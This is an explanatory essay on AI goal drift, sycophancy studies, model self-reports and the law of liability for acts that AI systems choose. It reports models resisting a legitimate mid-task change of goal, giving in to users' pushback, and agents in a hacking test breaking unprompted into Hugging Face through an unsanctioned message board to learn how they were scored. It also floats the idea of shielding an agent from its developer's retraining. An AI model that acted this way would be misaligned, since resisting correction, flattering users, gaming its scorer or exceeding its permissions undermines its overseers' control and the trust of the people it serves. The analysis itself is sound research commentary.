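Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran the first study of "goal drift" by putting language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. Each model's standing instructions gave it a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails from staff and investors that favoured the other goal without directly instructing it to switch.

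The drift score compares what the model buys with and without this pressure. If it puts 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that fit its goal without pressure, and 60 per cent under pressure, its score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then kept its goal almost perfectly.

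The models drifted more easily toward lower emissions than toward higher profits. Training may have given them a preference for protecting the environment, or the environmental messages may have been more persuasive.

Newer models do much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, using more explicit instructions. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted in 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini still did.

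Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini drift from its assigned goal for 30 steps before a newer model took over, with the full record of what GPT-4o-mini had done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and in a longer variant only GPT-5.1 did. In that variant, many of the other models recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The text another model had left behind changed their behaviour more than 30 quarters of complaining emails had.

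A low drift score is not always a sign of a better agent. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructions halfway through, from seeking profits to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, resisting a change made by people entitled to make it. In a different test, an agent managing an emergency room queue is told to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients may die while they wait, and messages from the hospital urge the agent to treat the sickest first. If it does, the score counts this as drift, even though a human nurse who did the same would be responding to a very good reason.

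These experiments measure how consistently an agent follows an instruction. The scores can't distinguish an agent that changed its mind for a reason from one that lost track of what it was doing. The cause of the drift is better evidence of which happened. Arike and colleagues found that models increasingly copied patterns in the record of their own actions as it grew longer, which looks more like habit than persuasion.

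Programs that write software show a similar mixture. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested such agents with constraints in their standing instructions and found that they broke some much more readily than others. The paper lists pressure, the length of the record and the model's own values as factors. Those values presumably came from training, so an agent may resist the person instructing it because of how its developer trained it.

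### Giving up a correct answer

Instead of changing a model's goal, a user can simply insist that its answer is wrong. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model gives in just to agree. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models from eight developers on 200 questions, with their extended reasoning switched off. After the model had answered, the user pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion three times. The models' final replies adopted it at very different rates:

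| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a plain factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that only several clues together refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

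When models gave in to pushback on hard puzzles, it was mostly on puzzles they could not reliably solve anyway, so they were not abandoning an answer they knew. Yang and colleagues checked this by testing each model on the puzzles without pushback. Models gave in 3.5 per cent of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve, compared with 35.5 per cent on puzzles they could not. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not give in on any puzzle when set to their maximum level of reasoning.

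How the user argued made little difference. Appeals to authority, false dilemmas and emotional pleas worked slightly less well than plain repetition. This doesn't show good judgement, because repetition is no reason to change an answer either.

The 77 per cent for personal choices is harder to judge, because these questions have no correct answer and a model may reasonably support a user's decision. The rate ranged from 38.6 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 99.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, so models from different developers evidently have very different dispositions.

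Yang and colleagues compare these results with two kinds of human conformity: following others because they may know better, and following them to fit in. These categories help classify the models' behaviour, but we can't compare the models' rates with those in Solomon Asch's classic experiments, because his participants each faced a unanimous group and each model faced a single user. We also can't compare them with Milgram's 65 per cent, because his volunteers had an experimenter in front of them and many thought they were hurting someone.

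Resistance has a cost, because the user is sometimes right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, that it didn't seem right. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of right answers the model then drops, and *c* the share of wrong answers it then corrects, its accuracy changes by

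$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

With room for a long reply, Qwen3-4B initially got 66 per cent of its answers right. After the challenge, it dropped 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by about 5.7 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started with more than 76 per cent right would have lost accuracy. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and the challenge no longer raised its accuracy.

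Lee also tried to stop the model from dropping right answers when a user objected, by altering its internal activity while it answered without reasoning. The most effective setting stopped Qwen3-4B from dropping any right answers, but the model also corrected fewer of its wrong ones, with the rate falling from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. The change had made it more stubborn but no better at telling when the user was right. With long replies, dropping right answers and correcting wrong ones no longer seemed to depend on the same internal signal. Reasoning apparently lets a model respond to whether the user is right, and not just to the objection.

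Not all studies find that challenges help. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges make models give up correct answers but don't repair wrong ones. Its results include short factual questions, which may require little reasoning, while Lee used exam questions. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, and an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34 per cent.

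Some longer tests also involve requests that a model ought to refuse. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) gave 60 models from 13 developers scenes in which a user pushes four times for something like a doctor's note covering a sick day he didn't take. Newer models gave in less often, although the data can't show whether this is because they are more capable or developers now train them differently. In six of the scenes, Anthropic's models gave in 7 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 38 per cent and Meta's 58 per cent.

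Parikh decided which position the model should keep, and says that readers may disagree. In one scene, a student wants to leave nursing school in her last semester to run an online shop. Most current models warned her twice and then apologised for warning her. Parikh counts this as giving in, though a friend might well do the same.

*SPINE* (2026) found that models resist unethical requests better than they resist false assumptions. It suggests that developers train models to refuse unethical requests but don't give them comparable training in defending a fact against someone who keeps disputing it. If so, much of what looks like firmness of character depends on which situations a developer prepared the model for. The same is partly true of people, since a child whose parents drilled her never to get into a stranger's car may still give in to other kinds of pressure.

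### What models say about their own choices

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) made an early attempt to test language models for free will, based on what they said about moral dilemmas. Porter argued that a deterministic system has free will in Dennett's sense if it can deliberate, act on its values and respond to reasons. Porter tested ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, using a setting meant to remove randomness from their replies.

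Porter asked each model to imagine a self-driving car that could either run over two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. The model rated both outcomes from −100 to +100 and chose one. All four models chose to sacrifice the passenger. When Porter said that the passenger was the model's mother, all four chose to save her instead. Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until the model changed its choice, and repeated this with friends pleading and judging the decision. Finally, Porter asked the model to review its choices.

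| Model | Pedestrians needed before it sacrificed its "mother" | The same, with friends pleading | Disagreed with some of its own choices | Proposed changing its principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 | Yes | No |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 | No | No |

The models were more inclined to save the pedestrians when there were more of them, as most people would be, and they also took the relationship into account. This is weak evidence that they can recognise reasons, which is the receptivity part of Fischer and Ravizza's test.

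The ratings are less impressive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated killing two pedestrians to save its mother +20, on the desirable side of the scale. ChatGPT-4 and o1-preview gave ratings below the scale's minimum of −100. When friends pleaded, ChatGPT-4 rated both outcomes −100 and still chose one. We would expect the ratings to be more orderly if they reflected values that guided the choices.

Porter's standard was also easy to meet. The hypothesis would have failed if the models' decisions had stayed the same whatever Porter changed, so almost any program that responds to its input would have passed. Porter says that all four models "experienced cognitive dissonance", meaning discomfort at their own inconsistency, but the prompt had asked them to look for inconsistencies and describe any dissonance they felt. Language models are trained on many people's descriptions of such discomfort, so a model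 could write a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. The situation was also hypothetical, since a model has no mother and nobody died. Porter acknowledges that the study used few dilemmas and few models.

Researchers can still use self-reports to check whether a model gives the same answer when they reword the question, and whether its answer predicts what it later does. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, an apparently minor change mattered a lot. When users sounded joyful, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 85 per cent of their personal choices after they had pushed once. When those users then turned despairing but kept pushing the same choice, its endorsements fell to 30 per cent. At the same point in the conversation, it endorsed 72 per cent of the choices of users who had been despairing throughout. A sudden change of mood may be a good reason for caution, so the drop isn't simply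 inconsistency, but anyone who had asked only once would have misjudged the model's views.

A model's statements can also differ from its behaviour within a single reply. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80 per cent of its replies by conceding to the user but dropped only 19.7 per cent of its correct answers, so its concessions were a poor guide to whether it had changed its answer. Similarly, Arike and colleagues scored stock purchases instead of asking models about their goals, because models may not report their goals faithfully.

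### Breaking into Hugging Face

In all these experiments, someone else gave the model its goal or started the argument. In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had asked them to. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

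METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not give the real reason for its actions. But this explanation fits the behaviour better than the idea that the agents had turned against their developer.

The break-in was unprompted in that no instruction called for it. It was also quite autonomous by Bonicalzi and Haggard's measure, which is how much of the information guiding an action the agent generates. The 700 agents that took part acted independently of OpenAI, but they may not have decided independently of one another. Menon and colleagues' agents often continued a course of action they found in another agent's record, and agents reading a shared message board may have done the same. We also can't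 tell from the count whether the other 500 or so refused to take part or never came across the plan.

Exceeding instructions doesn't by itself show that an agent has a goal of its own. The agents may have broken in because knowing how the scorer works would help them pass the test they were assigned. Training may also have instilled a more general goal. Developers often train models by rewarding high scores, and a model could learn from this to find out how it is being scored, even when nobody wants it to. Kokko's game program also pursued the score instead of what its designers wanted.

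Researchers could partly separate these explanations by repeating the test in a sealed simulation. If agents that already know the scoring rules no longer try to break in, the attack was probably a way of getting information for the task. If they still try when there is no score to gain, training has probably given them a goal that the task doesn't explain. That goal would be theirs in the sense that it drives what they do, even though it came from training. Researchers could also show the agents the harm their goal causes and see whether they give it up in their actions as well as their words.

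## How law treats acts that a machine chose

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face though nobody had told them to. If someone sues over an act like that, a judge has to decide which person or company is liable, whatever goal the agents had. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines learn, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

### The responsibility gap

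Matthias starts from Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people are responsible only for what they suitably control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. This idea is easy to apply to ordinary products. The manufacturer specifies what a product will do, and the buyer takes over control of it on that basis. A buyer who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

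Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a robot dog that experiments with its walk in a family's flat, finds that galloping saves battery power, and injures a small child by running into him. The robot learned to gallop after it left the factory, so neither the parents nor the manufacturer could have predicted it. A machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that don't work, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for everything it does. He thinks people will not give these machines up, so they will need moral and legal ways to deal with this gap in responsibility.

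The argument depends on how precisely a manufacturer has to foresee the harm. The manufacturer could not have predicted this gallop, but it could have predicted that a robot which varies its own movements would sometimes hit someone, just as dog owners can foresee a bite without knowing whom their dog will bite. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without adequate warnings, but adds that there may be no safer kind to sell. That is a reasonable defence of a Mars rover, which has to cope with unknown terrain, but a company can decide not to sell a toy.

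Matthias also discusses moral and legal responsibility together, though one can exist without the other. A judge can order a company to pay for an injury without finding that anyone in the company deserves blame.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund.

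The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, including interest and fees.

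The decision clearly rejects the idea that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, but it doesn't test Matthias's argument, which concerns companies that take every reasonable precaution and still can't predict what their machine will do. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers found that the company had been careless.

### An excuse that California ruled out

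California's legislature went further with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell linked the bill to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

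*AB 316* (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025), an analysis for state senators, found no defendant who had won with this defence. It cited Moffatt's case as an attempt, quoting a news report that attributed the words "separate legal entity" to the airline. But the words were Rivers's summary of the airline's position.

Two business groups objected that the bill might prevent companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final text lets defendants offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether another person or entity was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

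The California statute leaves much of Matthias's problem in place because it doesn't guarantee that a person or company will pay. The robot's manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the robot acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the gallop. In an ordinary negligence case, that might be enough to win.

### Products that keep learning

The European Union's revised rules on defective products deal with foreseeability more directly. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) explains that a product is generally defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Judges must now consider, among other things,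 a product's ability to keep learning after deployment.

The directive also treats software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), manufacturers can't use the defence that a defect arose after they sold the product if software, including updates, caused the defect.

The injured child's parents would therefore not have to show that the manufacturer could have predicted the gallop. They could argue that people are entitled to expect a toy not to teach itself a dangerous way of running. The manufacturer would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the robot was harmless when it left the factory.

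Matthias also gives a harder example, a program that looks for lung cancer in cell samples in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means it raises more false alarms. The directive expressly covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a healthy patient who became ill from the shock of a false alarm might have a claim. But one false alarm doesn't make the program defective if it works as well as people are entitled to expect. The patient might then get no compensation, much as she might if a careful doctor had made the mistake.

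Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover only products that reach the market or go into service after that date. Germany published its act in October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German judges will presume a product defective if the defendant ignores an order to disclose evidence. This should help people who can't inspect a system themselves. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Spain was still at an early stage in late October and that the old and new rules are expected to operate side by side for about ten years. The UK's Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product too, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

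Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company hacked by another company's AI agents could not use it. The rules may also not cover harm from a system still in testing if it has not yet reached the market or gone into service. Recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing, have renewed calls for separate liability rules (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal, and lawmakers were divided in October over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

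### Electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution that Fenyk quotes, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a long-term legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Czech author Jan Kubíček replied that it would be better to adapt the existing rules for people and companies that develop, program and use AI.

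EU legislators have done roughly what Kubíček recommended. In a 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the European Parliament said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The EU's 2024 AI Act does not make them legal persons either.

Supporters of electronic personhood can point out that companies are legal persons without being human. List argues that companies can even have free will, by the same three conditions he applies to machines. But a company can usually pay damages because it has assets, whereas a robot could pay only if its manufacturer or owner gave it money. If that money ran out, the victim would not be fully compensated, while the people who had profited from the robot kept their gains. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the California analysis quotes, gives a similar warning. Compulsory insurance would help, but legislators could just as easily require the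 manufacturer to carry it.

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. These laws don't settle whether a machine can choose, since Idaho's covers chimpanzees too, and they plausibly have free will on List's account.

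Legal personhood could nevertheless affect who pays damages. California still allows a defendant to present evidence that "any other person or entity" was at fault. If the state recognised an AI system as a person, its developer could try to shift part of the liability onto the system, which might have no money to pay it.

### Why criminal law needs a will

Civil judges can order payment without blaming anyone, but a criminal conviction normally expresses blame. Fenyk argues that a machine could not be guilty under Czech law because it has no will, and several conditions for guilt require one. An offence needs conduct, which Czech lawyers understand as the outward expression of a will. It also needs intent or negligence, and Fenyk analyses both in terms of will. The offender must also have been sane, which includes being able to control his actions.

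Fenyk doesn't think the law could avoid this problem by treating a machine like a company. Czech courts can convict a company because a person acts for it and the law attributes that person's fault to the company. When a machine does something that no careful person could have foreseen, there may be no human fault to attribute. If someone was at fault, prosecutors can charge that person.

He also rejects a comparison with people who put themselves into a state of insanity, for example by drinking, and then do something that would otherwise be a crime. Czech law punishes them because they were at fault for getting into that state, but a machine that becomes dangerous through learning has no such earlier fault.

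Fenyk's reasons for denying that machines have a will vary in strength. He says that their actions result from predefined algorithms and that humans set their goals. But he accepts that people can be responsible even if causes determine their behaviour, so the fact that a machine's behaviour has causes can't be enough to rule out a will. Also, nobody writes down in advance everything that a learning machine will do. Fenyk also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no consciousness, intentions or free will, but developers could train a model to say that or the opposite.

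Fenyk's more serious reason is that machines lack consciousness and moral judgement. Moral judgement matters in criminal law, as the insanity defence shows. It is less clear whether guilt also requires consciousness, and he largely assumes that it does.

Fenyk argues that prosecutors should look for human fault. A developer who ignored a known flaw in the training data might be guilty of negligent homicide if the system killed someone. If the developer took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the death, no crime was committed, and the victim's family would have to rely on civil law. Fenyk thus accepts that a responsibility gap can remain in criminal law. This seems right, because convicting a careful engineer just to close the gap would be the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

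To prevent such deaths, Fenyk suggests a new offence for anyone who, even through negligence, creates or operates an autonomous system that could endanger life, or fails to take reasonable measures to control it. Read literally, the first part would cover every manufacturer of self-driving cars, however careful. Italy has adopted a narrower offence. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI if this endangers life or safety, whatever the machine later chooses.

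### If a machine met List's conditions

Suppose an AI agent that manages a customer's savings transfers them to a stranger, and a court accepts that the agent meets List's conditions of intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. Fenyk would say that the agent only imitates a human will, but he offers no test for telling an imitated will from a real one.

Even if the court rejected Fenyk's objection, the agent would not necessarily be guilty. List regards free will as a descriptive notion that helps explain behaviour, and moral responsibility as a normative one. Free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. An agent that had free will but no capacity for moral thought would be much like a chimpanzee that takes someone's food. The chimpanzee chose to take it, but we would hold whoever was supposed to be supervising the animal responsible.

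The developer might still try to use the finding to argue, as in the English heroin case *Kennedy*, that someone else's free decision caused the harm. This argument would be weak, because an agent that can't think morally is more like the people that rule excludes than like a competent adult. In a Californian civil case, AB 316 would probably bar the argument anyway.

The case changes if the agent also understood that taking the savings was wrong, could have refrained for that reason, and took them anyway. List thinks that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility, and this agent would be a strong candidate. Fenyk could no longer rely on the agent's lack of moral judgement, so his argument would depend mainly on consciousness. But blaming the agent would not have to excuse the company behind it. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees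 cause at work, even though the employees acted freely.

The benefit of punishing the agent is less clear. A fine would have little effect unless the agent had money it cared about keeping, and a prison sentence would have little effect on a program that its owner can pause or copy. Retraining might prevent another theft, but the developer can already do that without a trial. But if retraining an agent that can weigh moral reasons is like brainwashing Beth, the agent might need a hearing to protect it from its developer as well as to establish its guilt.
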